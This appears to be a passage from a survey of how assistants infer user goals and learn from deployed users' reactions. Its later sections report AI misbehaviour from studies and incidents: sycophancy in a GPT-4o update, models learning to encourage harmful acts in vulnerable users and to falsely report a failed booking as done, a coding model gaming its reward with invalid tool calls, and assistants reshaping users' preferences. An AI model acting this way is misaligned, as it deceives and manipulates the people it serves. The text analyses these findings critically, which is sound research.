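Ma and colleagues give the example of a user who wants either cocoa or noodles. Suppose the robot starts at 50-50, and the user says "I'd like something sweet" and then "I haven't eaten all day". With invented likelihoods, the updates are:

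| The user's words | Likelihood if cocoa | Likelihood if noodles | Chance of cocoa afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'd like something sweet" | 0.08 | 0.01 | 89% |
| "I haven't eaten all day" | 0.02 | 0.06 | 73% |

Only the ratio of the two likelihoods matters. The first remark is eight times as likely from someone who wants cocoa, and the second is three times as likely from someone who wants noodles, so the final odds are 8 to 3 in favour of cocoa. A remark like "I'm cold" might be equally likely in both cases, which would leave the odds unchanged.

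Applying this to conversation raises two difficulties. Someone has to supply a likelihood for every sentence a user might say, and the rule can only divide probability among the goals in $G$. If the user wants cake but $G$ contains only cocoa and noodles, the robot will still divide all its probability between those two.

### Letting a language model fill in the list

Language models help with both difficulties. They can ask questions that don't depend on a list. In 2023, Li, Tamkin and colleagues proposed having a language model ask the user open-ended questions, an approach known as generative active task elicitation (GATE). A question like "Is there anything your guests can't eat?" can reveal a nut allergy that no designer thought of. The reply can also carry more than one bit of information. For example, "No dairy, no nuts, and it's for twelve" answers several yes-or-no questions at once.

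An assistant can also learn without asking questions. PRELUDE, which Ge Gao and colleagues introduced in 2024, infers a user's preferences from her edits to the assistant's output. Like a comparison, though, an edit doesn't show the reason for the preference. A user who changes "butter" to "margarine" on a shopping list the assistant wrote may be vegan, allergic to dairy or short of money.

GOOD (GOals from Open-ended Dialogue), the system built by Ma and colleagues, goes further and uses a language model to write the list of goals itself. It repeats four steps as the conversation goes on:

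1. It proposes goals that would fit what the user has said, including some that she hasn't stated.
2. It drops goals that have become unlikely or irrelevant.
3. It ranks the remaining goals by how likely they are.
4. It acts on the likeliest goals, or continues the conversation if it is still unsure.

The first version, presented at a workshop in 2024, ranks goals with Bayes' rule and gets the likelihoods from role-play. The system prompts a language model to play a person who wants cocoa and measures how much probability the model gives to the user's actual words, then does the same for noodles. Nobody has to write a rule that connects "sweet" with cocoa, because the model learned the connection in pretraining.

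Ma and colleagues also added an "unspecified goal" to detect when the right goal was missing from the list. For this goal, the model plays a person without any stated goal. Suppose the user says "I'd like something refreshing", and the likelihood of those words is 0.002 for cocoa, 0.001 for noodles and 0.004 for the unspecified goal. Her words are more likely from a person without a stated goal than from someone who wants cocoa or noodles, so the system proposes new goals, such as iced tea.

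This trigger works only when every listed goal fits badly. If a user wants cake, which isn't listed, but says "I'd like something sweet", the listed goal of cocoa fits her words well. The robot then ranks cocoa above the unspecified goal and may bring it to her without considering cake.

Role-play also requires a model that reveals the probability of each word, which ruled out many commercial models. The later version of GOOD instead shows a language model the conversation and two sets of goals, and asks which is more likely. The winner gets two win points and the loser two loss points. If both seem equally likely, each gets a win point, and if both seem equally unlikely, each gets a loss point. GOOD treats the goal set's true win rate as a Beta distribution, whose mean is

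$$\frac{\text{wins}+1}{\text{wins}+\text{losses}+2}$$

It acts on a goal set if this mean is at least 0.85 and the variance is at most 0.02. A set that wins its first three comparisons qualifies, with a mean of 0.875 and a variance of 0.012. A set that has lost one comparison would need eight wins to qualify.

However, these comparisons aren't independent pieces of evidence about the user. The same model can produce three wins by rereading the same conversation, so the variance can shrink even if the user says nothing more.

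The later version is based on an open-universe assistance game, in which the user has a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change. A user might begin with "buy cake ingredients", narrow it to "vanilla cake for 12" and later add "no dairy". The reward is the number of the user's current goals that are satisfied. This rule gives an allergy the same weight as a brand preference, so a basket that contains dairy but meets four other goals would score higher than a safe basket that meets two. Ma and colleagues say the framework can be extended to include constraints, which would be needed to handle an allergy.

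### Ranking goals is easier than thinking of them

Ma and colleagues tested the ranking step separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. In one condition, a language model rephrased each of the five answers in four ways, giving 20 candidate goals that always included the right one. In the other, the model came up with ten candidates itself, with no guarantee that any was right. These are the average accuracies over three runs:

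| Method | Right answer on the list | Right answer not guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparisons | 100% | 33.3% |
| Asking for the likeliest goal | 58.9–63.3% | 32.2–34.4% |
| Asking for a probability for each goal | 55.6–61.1% | 26.7–33.3% |
| Answering from the whole question | – | 36.7% |
| Answering from a summary | – | 33.3% |

When the right answer was guaranteed to be on the list, comparing candidates in pairs worked far better than asking a model to judge them all at once. The advantage disappeared without that guarantee, since a better ranking method can't make up for a missing candidate. Every method then scored between 27% and 37%, a difference of about three questions, and the best result came from answering directly with no list of goals.

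Language models therefore loosen the old restriction but don't remove it. The designer no longer has to write the list, but the right goal still has to be on it. (These were questions with correct answers, not conversations with users, whose replies could help the model think of better candidates.)

Ma and colleagues tested the full system in simulated conversations about groceries, household chores and programming. One grocery shopper was a busy graduate student who can't eat gluten and loves chocolate lava cake. GPT-4o-mini played the users, and other language models scored the results. To check these scores, Ma and colleagues had people rate some of the grocery and robot results, and their ratings correlated strongly with the model ratings (0.99 and 0.85).

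In every domain, at least one of GOOD's seven configurations matched or beat two baselines, one given the whole conversation and the other a summary. Each baseline had only one configuration, so GOOD had more chances to get a high score by luck. GOOD cost somewhat more per round because it calls the language model more often, and its conversations usually went on for longer. It scored far higher on interpretability, largely because the measure penalised systems that didn't display their goals. The list of goals may still help users see and correct what the assistant has assumed.

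Human raters evaluated the first version of GOOD 13 times for groceries and 19 times for the household robot. Ma and colleagues found no significant improvement over a baseline that acted on the full dialogue without tracking goals, but GOOD did beat a version that tracked goals without using role-play to rank them.

These experiments compare GOOD only with other ways of prompting a language model, not with RLHF, so the results show at most that an explicit list of goals helps a model use a conversation. They don't show whether GOOD can represent as many goals as a model trained on preferences, or how many human comparisons it replaces. GOOD needs no preference dataset of its own because its language models already encode a lot of information about cakes and people.

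### Do assistants find out what users want?

A model that knows a lot about people won't necessarily ask a user what she wants. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with travel planning. GPT-4o plays a user who starts by giving only the outline of a trip. She only ever hints at her preferences, either when the assistant asks about the relevant topic or after several turns without progress. A user who wants direct flights might say that she keeps a tight schedule and likes to minimise time in transit.

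Claude 4 Sonnet uncovered the most preferences, but still only 34% of them. It learned 26% by asking, and the user volunteered the other 8%. GPT-4o picked a suitable option for 36% of the flights, hotels and other bookings, the highest rate of any model. About a quarter of the relevant options were suitable, so this isn't far above guessing, although the search tool was also deliberately unreliable.

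When the assistants could submit several options for each booking and only the best one counted, GPT-4o's overall score rose from 0.33 to 0.71, yet it uncovered only 15% of the preferences. Offering several options without learning what the user wants can be a reasonable strategy for a shopping website, where the user can choose from a page of results, but not for a robot that has to deliver one basket.

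UserBench assumes that users know what they want from the start. *ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark for shopping and travel assistants, includes preferences that users form or adjust along the way. It has 100 scenarios in each area, with about five preferences per shopping task and eleven per trip. This is how well Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the five models tested, satisfied each kind in the tasks it completed, on a scale from 0 to 1:

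| Kind of preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, but not mentioned at first | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Impossible to satisfy, with an acceptable fallback | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Formed only after seeing relevant information | 0.23 | 0.65 |

The scores for flexible preferences are high partly because an assistant gets some credit even when it doesn't satisfy them. The last kind is hard because a direct question can't uncover it. Someone shopping for running shoes may never have heard of carbon-fibre plates, and only finds out that she wants them when the assistant mentions a shoe that has them. Lists and Bayes' rule don't help much here because there is no goal to infer yet, so the assistant has to show her options first and learn from her reactions.

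An assistant satisfies the user completely only if it gets every preference right, and the best rate was 29% for shopping and 21% for travel. These rates are low partly because there are many preferences to get right. An assistant that got each preference right 90% of the time would get all eleven right on only 31% of trips with eleven independent preferences.

The models often sent users few questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 sent the user no messages in at least half of its completed shopping tasks. *ACCORD* also tested a prompt that made the assistant state, before each action, whether it was unsure about a preference, but this didn't reliably help. Claude's average number of messages rose from 4.5 to 7.5 on travel tasks, but its score rose only from 0.810 to 0.825. Two of the weaker models sent so many questions that they often ran out of turns.

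*ACCORD* cites earlier work suggesting that RLHF may be partly responsible, because it mainly optimises single responses. When raters compare two replies to one prompt, a clarifying question may look less helpful than a complete answer, even if the question would lead to a better result later in the conversation.

Both benchmarks use simulated users who follow strict rules about when to reveal a preference, but real people may volunteer more information or contradict themselves. Neither benchmark included any model released in 2026, so current models may do better.

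### Watching as well as asking

A robot that works beside someone can also learn her goals from what she does. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) presents BALI, a system for a robot that helps with cooking. If a user says she wants a sweet, healthy breakfast and fetches oats and fruit, the likely goals include oatmeal and a parfait. The robot might then ask whether she wants something warm or chilled.

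BALI asks a question when its uncertainty outweighs the cost of interrupting. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of its beliefs about the goal, and asks if

$$-\sum_g p(g)\log p(g) \;>\; C(t)\,\log n$$

where $n$ is the number of plausible goals. The cost $C(t)$ is high just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum, which stops the robot from asking several questions in a row. With four equally likely dishes, the robot asks as soon as $C(t)$ falls below 1. If one dish has a probability of 70% and the others 10% each, it waits until the cost is below 0.68. It then picks the question that should reduce the entropy most.

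Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated cooking sessions with 30 recipes that the robot didn't know in advance:

| Method | Steps at which the top guess was right | Robot mistakes per session |
|---|---|---|
| GOOD | 56.7% | 13.4 |
| BALI, no questions | 57.5% | 4.9 |
| BALI with questions, small language model | 75.2% | 4.1 |
| BALI with questions, larger language model | 78.9% | 3.1 |

Watching the user and planning ahead greatly reduced the number of mistakes but hardly improved the robot's best guess at the recipe. Asking an average of only two questions per session improved that guess by about 18 points. GOOD had a harder task here because it didn't use the cook's actions.

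With questions, BALI's last wrong guess reportedly came 6–7% of the way through a session on average. This is hard to reconcile with the other figures, because a robot that is wrong at more than 20% of steps must still make wrong guesses after that point. The evidence from real kitchens is also limited to three trials with members of the research group, in which the robot needed 12 to 14 seconds for each step.

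In a further experiment, the researchers gave BALI all 30 recipes, along with many possible ways of preparing each, and trained a classifier on 300,000 simulated action sequences. When BALI could ask questions, its top guess was right 95% of the time, after an average of 1.2 questions. The user had fewer questions to answer because the designers had supplied so much information beforehand, and the result applies only to those 30 recipes.

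In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), twelve participants used a joystick to make a robot arm do household tasks. A language model kept proposing goals that suited the scene, such as opening the oven. The robot used Bayes' rule to update each goal's probability, raising it when the participant pushed the joystick in the direction that goal required. Once a goal's probability passed 80%, the robot started to help with it. If no goal fitted the participant's movements, the robot handed back full control, so it did little harm if the language model had failed to propose the right goal.

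The system also estimates whether its list of goals is long enough. It samples many proposals from the language model and stops when few goals have come up only once. If 20 proposals include just one such goal, the estimated chance that the next proposal is already on the list is $1-1/20$, or 95%. But the user may still want something that the model would never propose, which this estimate doesn't account for.

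Eleven of the twelve participants preferred this system to the three alternatives. With it, participants completed tasks about as often and as quickly as when they controlled the arm entirely themselves, but they spent less time at the controls. On unfamiliar tasks, they had to control the arm themselves the first time, and the robot used those movements to write code for helping them later. All of them succeeded on the third attempt.

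Participants were less happy with CASPER, another system that uses a language model to guess the user's goal. It commits to a single guess and then takes over the task. Some participants complained that it "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal", and they had to override it until it guessed correctly. Wrong guesses therefore took up the user's time, as well as earning no reward as in the assistance-game example.

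## What goes wrong when a deployed model is trained on its own users' reactions?

When a user overrides an assistant's wrong guess, she also shows the developer what the assistant got wrong. People who use a chatbot rephrase their requests, complain, press thumbs-up buttons or keep the code it wrote for them. Unlike hired raters' comparisons, these reactions cost the developer nothing, and they come from the person whose goal the assistant is trying to meet. A user who asked for a cake knows whether she can eat it, while InstructGPT's labellers had to infer what a stranger wanted.

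### Turning complaints into comparisons

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sorted the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of the messages repeated a request and gave feedback on the previous reply. Another 5% repeated a request without feedback, and only 1.25% expressed praise. After the fifth turn of a conversation, 83% of messages gave feedback.

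Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI) turns user conversations into training pairs in two ways. In the first, a language model rewrites a reply to take the user's next message into account. For example, if a user asks for a cake recipe and answers the reply with "I can't have gluten", the model revises the recipe accordingly. The rewrite becomes the chosen output and the original the rejected one, so DPO trains the policy to get the reply right before the user complains.

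The second version covers requests that drew no follow-up. A language model summarises the user's past conversations in a short description, or persona, such as "avoids gluten, likes short recipes". The policy generates 64 replies to each request, a reward model scores them using the persona, and the highest- and lowest-scoring replies form a pair.

Jin and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and compared its replies with ChatGPT's original ones, using later conversations from 100 users and OpenAI's o3 as the judge. These are the win rates with and without a persona in the prompt at the time of use:

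| Training | Without persona | With persona |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 31.3% |
| Rewrites that ignore the user's feedback | 46.3% | 47.3% |
| Reward model that ignores the persona | 47.9% | 48.4% |
| RLHI, rewrites guided by feedback | 52.0% | 54.9% |
| RLHI, rewards based on the persona | 51.3% | 52.5% |

Most of the improvement came from preference training of any kind. Using the feedback added 6 to 8 points to the rewrites, and using the persona added 3 to 4 points to the rewards. In a study with ten people, both RLHI models beat the untrained one in over 70% of comparisons, but this result doesn't show how much the users' own reactions contributed.

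The free data also needed a lot of filtering. When Jin and colleagues stopped using reward models to remove bad rewrites, the gain from the first version fell from about 23 points to 2.5. The method therefore works well only for a developer who has already trained a good reward model or can get one from someone else.

These experiments used fixed conversation logs. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the researchers kept only the users' messages and had Llama write new replies, so the users' complaints were about ChatGPT's answers rather than Llama's. No user ever reacted to the trained model. Jin and colleagues expect major gains from training on live user reactions, but the model would then also affect the reactions it learns from.

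### Two live deployments

Cursor, which makes software for programmers, described such a loop in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026). The company reports that it collects billions of tokens of interactions with its coding model, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, checks it for regressions and releases it. Each cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the training data close to what the current model produces.

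Cursor ran an A/B test, giving some users the new version and others the old one. The new version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. The company gives no sample size or margin of error. The new version was also 10.3% faster, which may have pleased users by itself.

Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest increase in how much active users engaged was 19.4%. Training on prompts from conversations with the latest model, rather than with earlier models, raised the same measure by 10.6%.

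Even so, Meta kept comparisons by trained annotators as the primary reward signal because users' reactions remained noisy after extensive filtering. The team trained models to predict several reactions, including thumbs-up, "love" and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. Of these, the final method used only the predictions of thumbs-up and continuing, which helped to select examples for fine-tuning.

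The twelfth version shows reward over-optimisation in a deployed model. A reward model trained on user traffic scored it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. Engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. The next three versions stayed within this limit and engagement rose again, though the team had also changed its data and guidelines to reduce a surge in emojis.

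### Approval is not benefit

Engagement rises when a chatbot helps people, but also when it flatters them or keeps them talking. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update three days after the release finished.

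The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said the ratings probably made the shift larger, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI published no experiment that removed only the ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the problem the ratings caused.

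User approval misled OpenAI again when it decided whether to release the model. The usual tests looked good, and users in a small A/B test liked the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went with the users' reactions. Measuring approval in an A/B test is a poor way to check a model that was trained to win it.

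In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release, let concerns about behaviour block a launch, and give more weight to hands-on testing. OpenAI did not report in either statement whether these remedies work.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a reward model to predict "love" reactions, which the researchers chose partly because they correlate with users staying in the long term. Over ten past updates, the predicted rate of love reactions had a correlation of 0.95 with the real rate. But the researchers warn that the signal mainly captures positive tone, so training on it can reward flattery even though it correlates with retention. They recommend using it only alongside checks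 on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several behaviours over different periods instead of a single reaction. If a model starts gaining approval in a suspicious way, a developer can see which behaviour changed and penalise it. This helps only with harms that show up in one of the chosen behaviours.

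Datasets from paid raters have the same weakness. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how a slight bias towards agreement grows in training. Let $A$ be 1 if an answer endorses the belief stated in the prompt and 0 if it doesn't. When training begins to favour higher rewards, the rate of agreement moves in the direction of

$$\mathrm{Cov}(A,r)=p(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}}-\bar r_{\text{disagree}}\big)$$

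where $p$ is how often the starting model agrees, and the two averages are the mean rewards of its agreeing and disagreeing answers. Agreement increases whenever agreeing answers have the higher average.

Suppose the starting model agrees with mistaken users 30% of the time, and raters pick the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons. The 55% rate corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. If every agreeing answer scores exactly 0.2 higher than every non-agreeing one, the best policy at $\beta=0.1$ agrees with mistaken users 76% of the time.

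The paper proposes subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreeing answers, just large enough to stop agreement from increasing, which would be 0.2 here. In its computational experiments, reward gaps were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration. To apply the penalty well, a developer would also have to recognise when the user is right, since agreeing is then correct.

### Treating susceptible users differently

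A model trained on users' reactions can also learn which users will approve of a harmful answer. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using a safety-trained Llama model and simulated users. They repeatedly collected conversations that the users had rated very positively or very negatively and retrained the model on them.

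In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as use drugs. The researchers made some of these users "gameable", meaning that the users approved when the chatbot encouraged them and had backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them while giving most other users appropriate advice. This still happened when the gameable users' backgrounds didn't describe them as gullible.

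Simple arithmetic shows why being rare doesn't protect these users. Suppose that 2% of users approve of encouragement 90% of the time and of honest advice 30% of the time. The other 98% approve of encouragement 10% of the time and of honest advice 70% of the time. The chatbot's overall approval rates would be:

| The chatbot's behaviour | Approval |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 69.2% |
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
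| Encourages only the 2% | 70.4% |

Targeting the 2% gives the highest reward. In an A/B test, it would look like a modest improvement.

In another setting, a booking tool failed but users couldn't see the error, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the model stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. Filtering often reduced harm in other settings, although no version of it was clearly the best.

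Adding ordinary safety data, even as much as 75% of the training examples, improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. The tests were also unreliable here. When 2% of users were gameable, the model scored about the same on tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

These results show what training can produce when some users reward harmful answers, but they don't show how many real users do so. Language models played all the users, and Williams and colleagues call one of their four settings unrealistic. The trained models were small by current standards, with at most 27 billion parameters. Training on user approval has since produced sycophancy in live products, but the evidence on targeting is weaker. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has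 no evidence of a broad effect.

Paid raters are harder to target because the model usually has no information about the person judging its answer. It can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share, such as failing to notice an error. Williams and colleagues note that raters who chat with the model, as some did for Anthropic's HH dataset, are an exception because they reveal something about themselves. A personalised reward model, $r(x,y,u)$, removes this protection by design because it takes the user, $u$, as an input. This lets it score gluten-free baskets highly for one user, but it can also score flattery highly for another.

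### When the assistant changes what people want

Everything so far assumes that a user has a goal and that her reactions reveal it well or badly. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its example, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the developer trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may do better by soothing her worries about health than by encouraging healthy habits, and she may end up truly satisfied.

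To describe such cases, they let the reward function depend on the person's state of mind $\theta$, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The assistant's actions can change $\theta$. A developer who wants to add up rewards over time then has to decide whose state of mind to use for judging each step:

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The assistant benefits from making her easier to please |
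| The person's at the end | Any influence is acceptable if she approves afterwards |
| The person's at the start | The assistant holds her to views she might have outgrown |
| The person she would have become without the assistant | The assistant can't help her to do better than that |

Suppose an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first one at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. If each step is scored by Bob's rating at the time, showing him theories for $n$ steps gives a total reward of $100(n-2)$. The total is positive from the third step on, even though Bob didn't want the influence to start.

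Datasets collected in advance don't avoid this problem. A reward model trained once and used for a long time scores outcomes roughly as the person would have in their initial state of mind. If Bob already believed the theories when he gave his comparisons, the policy that scores best would keep him believing them. Retraining might not help, because he would give the same answers again. Ordinary RLHF on language models is closer to scoring by the person's final state of mind, since the answers may already have persuaded raters by the time they compare them.

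This argument is also relevant to OpenAI's plan to emphasise long-term satisfaction. A longer planning horizon discourages clickbait, which pleases people now but loses their trust later. But it also increases the incentive to influence Bob, because the initial loss matters less. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases with two states of mind and an irreversible change between them. If the changed person's average reward is higher than any available without the change, a sufficiently long horizon always makes it optimal to change them.

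They propose allowing only policies that every version of the person would accept over an assistant that does nothing. Among those, the developer picks one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. This rules out converting Bob, but it also rules out every other policy in his case except doing nothing. All eight objectives they compare either permit some objectionable influence or are too cautious to be useful. Their evidence consists of proofs and small invented examples in which the developer knows exactly how preferences change. They don't measure how much real assistants change what people want.

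### Who reacts, and who doesn't

Most users give no ratings, and those who do may differ from the rest. Suppose 10% of users love a gushing tone and rate one reply in 20, while everyone else rates one in 200. The 10% then supply 53% of the ratings. A developer who can tell the two groups apart can correct for this by giving each rating from the group that rates less often ten times as much weight, but no weighting can recover the views of people who never rate anything or who stop using the model.

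Meta deals with part of this by choosing which conversations to learn from. Nie and colleagues remove near-duplicates, control the mix of regions and languages, and cap each character at 3% of conversations. Annotators then judge the replies, so a quiet user's conversation can count as much as a talkative one's, but the annotators' opinions replace the users' own. Jin and colleagues found that RLHI gave better results with data from 1,268 users with a few interactions each than with a similar amount from ten heavy users.

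Careful sampling doesn't remove every bias, and paid raters introduce their own. Meta's model often replied in English to people who wrote in Hindi, partly because its reward model scored English replies higher. The team collected more Hindi comparisons and trained on failures from real conversations, which reduced the error rate from 75% to 1.5%.

Missing feedback can also lead a model to learn bad behavior. Cursor originally discarded any example in which its model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

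At another point, the model began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Unlike in the assistance-game example, there was no penalty for asking questions either, so the share of replies with edits fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users expose problems like this sooner than a simulation would. That is less plausible for flattery than for code, where a programmer soon notices that nothing has changed.

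### What the developer has to keep

A dataset for training a shared reward model doesn't need users' names, and compar:IA omits them. But to learn from a user's own history, a developer has to store her conversations, link them to each other and, in RLHI, write a persona summarizing what she is like. A detail such as "avoids gluten" makes the persona useful for personalization, but it may also reveal a medical condition.

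Meta uses rules and models to check conversations for high-risk identifiers before annotation and training, so that the data doesn't identify anyone. This suits a shared reward, which doesn't depend on who is speaking, but is less suitable for a personalised one, because the details that identify someone often explain what they want. Jin and colleagues leave privacy-preserving personalisation to future work.

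If a system stored a persona and added it to the prompt, instead of retraining on the user's conversations, the user could read and delete it. Removing the influence of her conversations from a trained model is much harder. But in Jin and colleagues' experiment, adding the persona to the prompt had little effect by itself. It slightly lowered the untrained model's overall win rate, and it raised the win rates of the RLHI models, which had trained with personas, by only 1 to 3 points.

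## When is a large shared dataset worth its cost?

A developer collects a shared dataset once, however many people use the model, whereas an assistant that infers goals by asking has to question every new user. Which approach takes less total human effort therefore depends on the number of users.

In this invented example, a shared dataset of 200,000 comparisons reduces the number of answers the assistant needs from each user from 20 to 10. Each comparison and each answer counts as one judgement.

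| Users | Dataset alone | 20 questions each | Dataset plus 10 questions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200,000 | 20,000 | 210,000 |
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 |
| 20,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 20 million | 10.2 million |

The dataset alone and the 20 questions take equal effort at 10,000 users. Above 20,000 users, the dataset plus 10 questions takes less effort than 20 questions. In general, a dataset of $D$ comparisons that cuts the number of questions from $q$ to $q'$ pays for itself once the number of users passes

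$$N=\frac{D}{q-q'}$$

If a shared dataset of 200,000 comparisons saved each user only one question, it would take 200,000 users to save as many questions as the dataset has comparisons. In simulated tests of information-directed exploration, 20,000 well-chosen comparisons worked as well as 200,000. If that held here and the dataset saved each user 10 questions, 2,000 users would be enough.

These totals assume that each user's goals stay the same and that the assistant remembers them. If goals change every session and the assistant has to ask again, the break-even points depend on the total number of sessions instead of the number of users. With 50 sessions per user, they fall from 10,000 and 20,000 users to 200 and 400. Changing goals favour the shared dataset, as long as it covers the new goals. For example, it may cover both a user's request for a cake this week and their request for camping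 food next week well. But if every round of sessions needed a new dataset, the break-even points would return to 10,000 and 20,000 users.

### What the count leaves out

The table doesn't account for differences in what the three options give users. With a shared dataset and no questions, everyone who types the same request gets the same compromise. This option looks cheap partly because it leaves out the work of finding out what each person wants.

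For *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) paid 20 people to judge the same 600 pairs of AI-generated app screens, collecting 12,000 judgements in total. On average, two people agreed on 62% of the pairs. Some people, for example, preferred dark themes and others light ones, and some cared more about readability than polish.

A new user answers eight comparisons, and Bayes' rule gives more weight to earlier raters whose choices resemble hers. To predict her choice between two new screens, the system finds the 100 most similar pairs in the dataset and takes a weighted vote of the raters' judgements. The researchers tested this by treating each rater in turn as the new user:

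| Method | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Existing model for judging interfaces | 56.5% |
| Shared judgements, no questions | 61.1% |
| Shared judgements and eight questions | 62.1% |

The shared judgements added almost five points to the existing model's accuracy, and the new user's answers to eight questions added about one. A method that used only those eight answers stayed near chance. Shared judgements may be able to raise accuracy further. Based on the agreement rates that Peng and colleagues report, always predicting the majority's choice would have been right for about 70% of individual choices. That figure is slightly inflated because each rater's own vote counts towards the majority.

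Peng and colleagues also ran a live study with 12 new users. The system generated 16 screens for each request and picked one. Its picks won 60% of comparisons against the other methods, while picks by a language model that had read the user's written preferences won 51%. They credit the eight answers for much of this. But they didn't test a version that used the shared judgements without any answers, and the offline results suggest it would have done nearly as well.

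The work also falls on different people. Each rater worked for 2.5 to 4 hours at $15.55 an hour, while eight comparisons take a new user two or three minutes. Together, 1,500 new users answer as many questions as the raters did. Users of an ordinary product aren't paid to answer and can leave if the questions annoy them, so a minute of their time may cost the developer more than a minute of a rater's.

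Interactive methods can also need more computation per conversation, as GOOD does, but how much more depends on the design. *Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Newman, Paxton and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways for a simulated household robot to learn where a user wants things put away. Updating a full neural network took about 400 million arithmetic operations. Updating a small table of weights took two operations for each combination of object and place, or 1,250 for 25 objects and 25 places.

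### How much of the efficiency is borrowed?

An assistant that needs only five answers from a new user has usually learned a lot from other people first. Suppose earlier data show that 60% of people who avoid gluten also avoid dairy, compared with 10% of everyone else. If a fifth of people avoid gluten, the chance that a new user avoids dairy is 20%. Once she says she avoids gluten, that chance rises to 60%, even if the assistant hasn't asked about dairy. Without the earlier data, the assistant couldn't infer anything about dairy from her answer.

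*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CAPE that is built on this principle. CAPE learns which preferences about an answer's style tend to occur together from complete profiles of simulated users. For example, a user who dislikes a conversational tone probably wants formal definitions. CAPE then asks a new user five questions, using Bayes' rule after each answer to update its prediction of the rest of her profile. A language model writes an answer to fit that profile.

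The researchers scored the answers on a scale where 0% is a generic answer and 100% is one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences:

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that asks its own questions | 22% | 29% | 31% | 18% |
| Reinforcement learning | 71% | 76% | 71% | 55% |
| Average preferences, no questions | 73% | 74% | 82% | 72% |
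| CAPE, five questions | 77% | 80% | 87% | 78% |

Using the average preferences of earlier users, without asking the new user any questions, gave 93–95% of CAPE's improvement over a generic answer. When Bose and colleagues removed what CAPE had learned about how preferences correlate, its scores stayed close to those from using the average preferences, no matter how many questions it asked. Choosing questions adaptively instead of at random saved only about one question per user.

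CAPE's training data for each subject covered 80 problems with 50 simulated users each, or 4,000 profiles. If each profile included values for all 15 of the preferences CAPE tracks, the data held about 60,000 answers. Collecting that many from new users, at five questions each, would take 12,000 people. The reinforcement learning system had access to the same profiles but only received a score at the end of each conversation. It ended up asking fixed questions and did worse than the average in three of the four subjects. Shared data therefore helped only when the method could learn from it how preferences relate to each other.

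GOOD also depends on data collected elsewhere, though less visibly, because the language models it uses have already been trained on huge amounts of text and, in the case of commercial chat models, on preference data.

A developer choosing a method today should compare only the additional cost of each option, because the money already spent on those models is the same whichever she picks. The same model can also help with groceries, travel and code, so several products can share the cost of its data. If ten products share the 200,000 comparisons equally, each product's share is 20,000.

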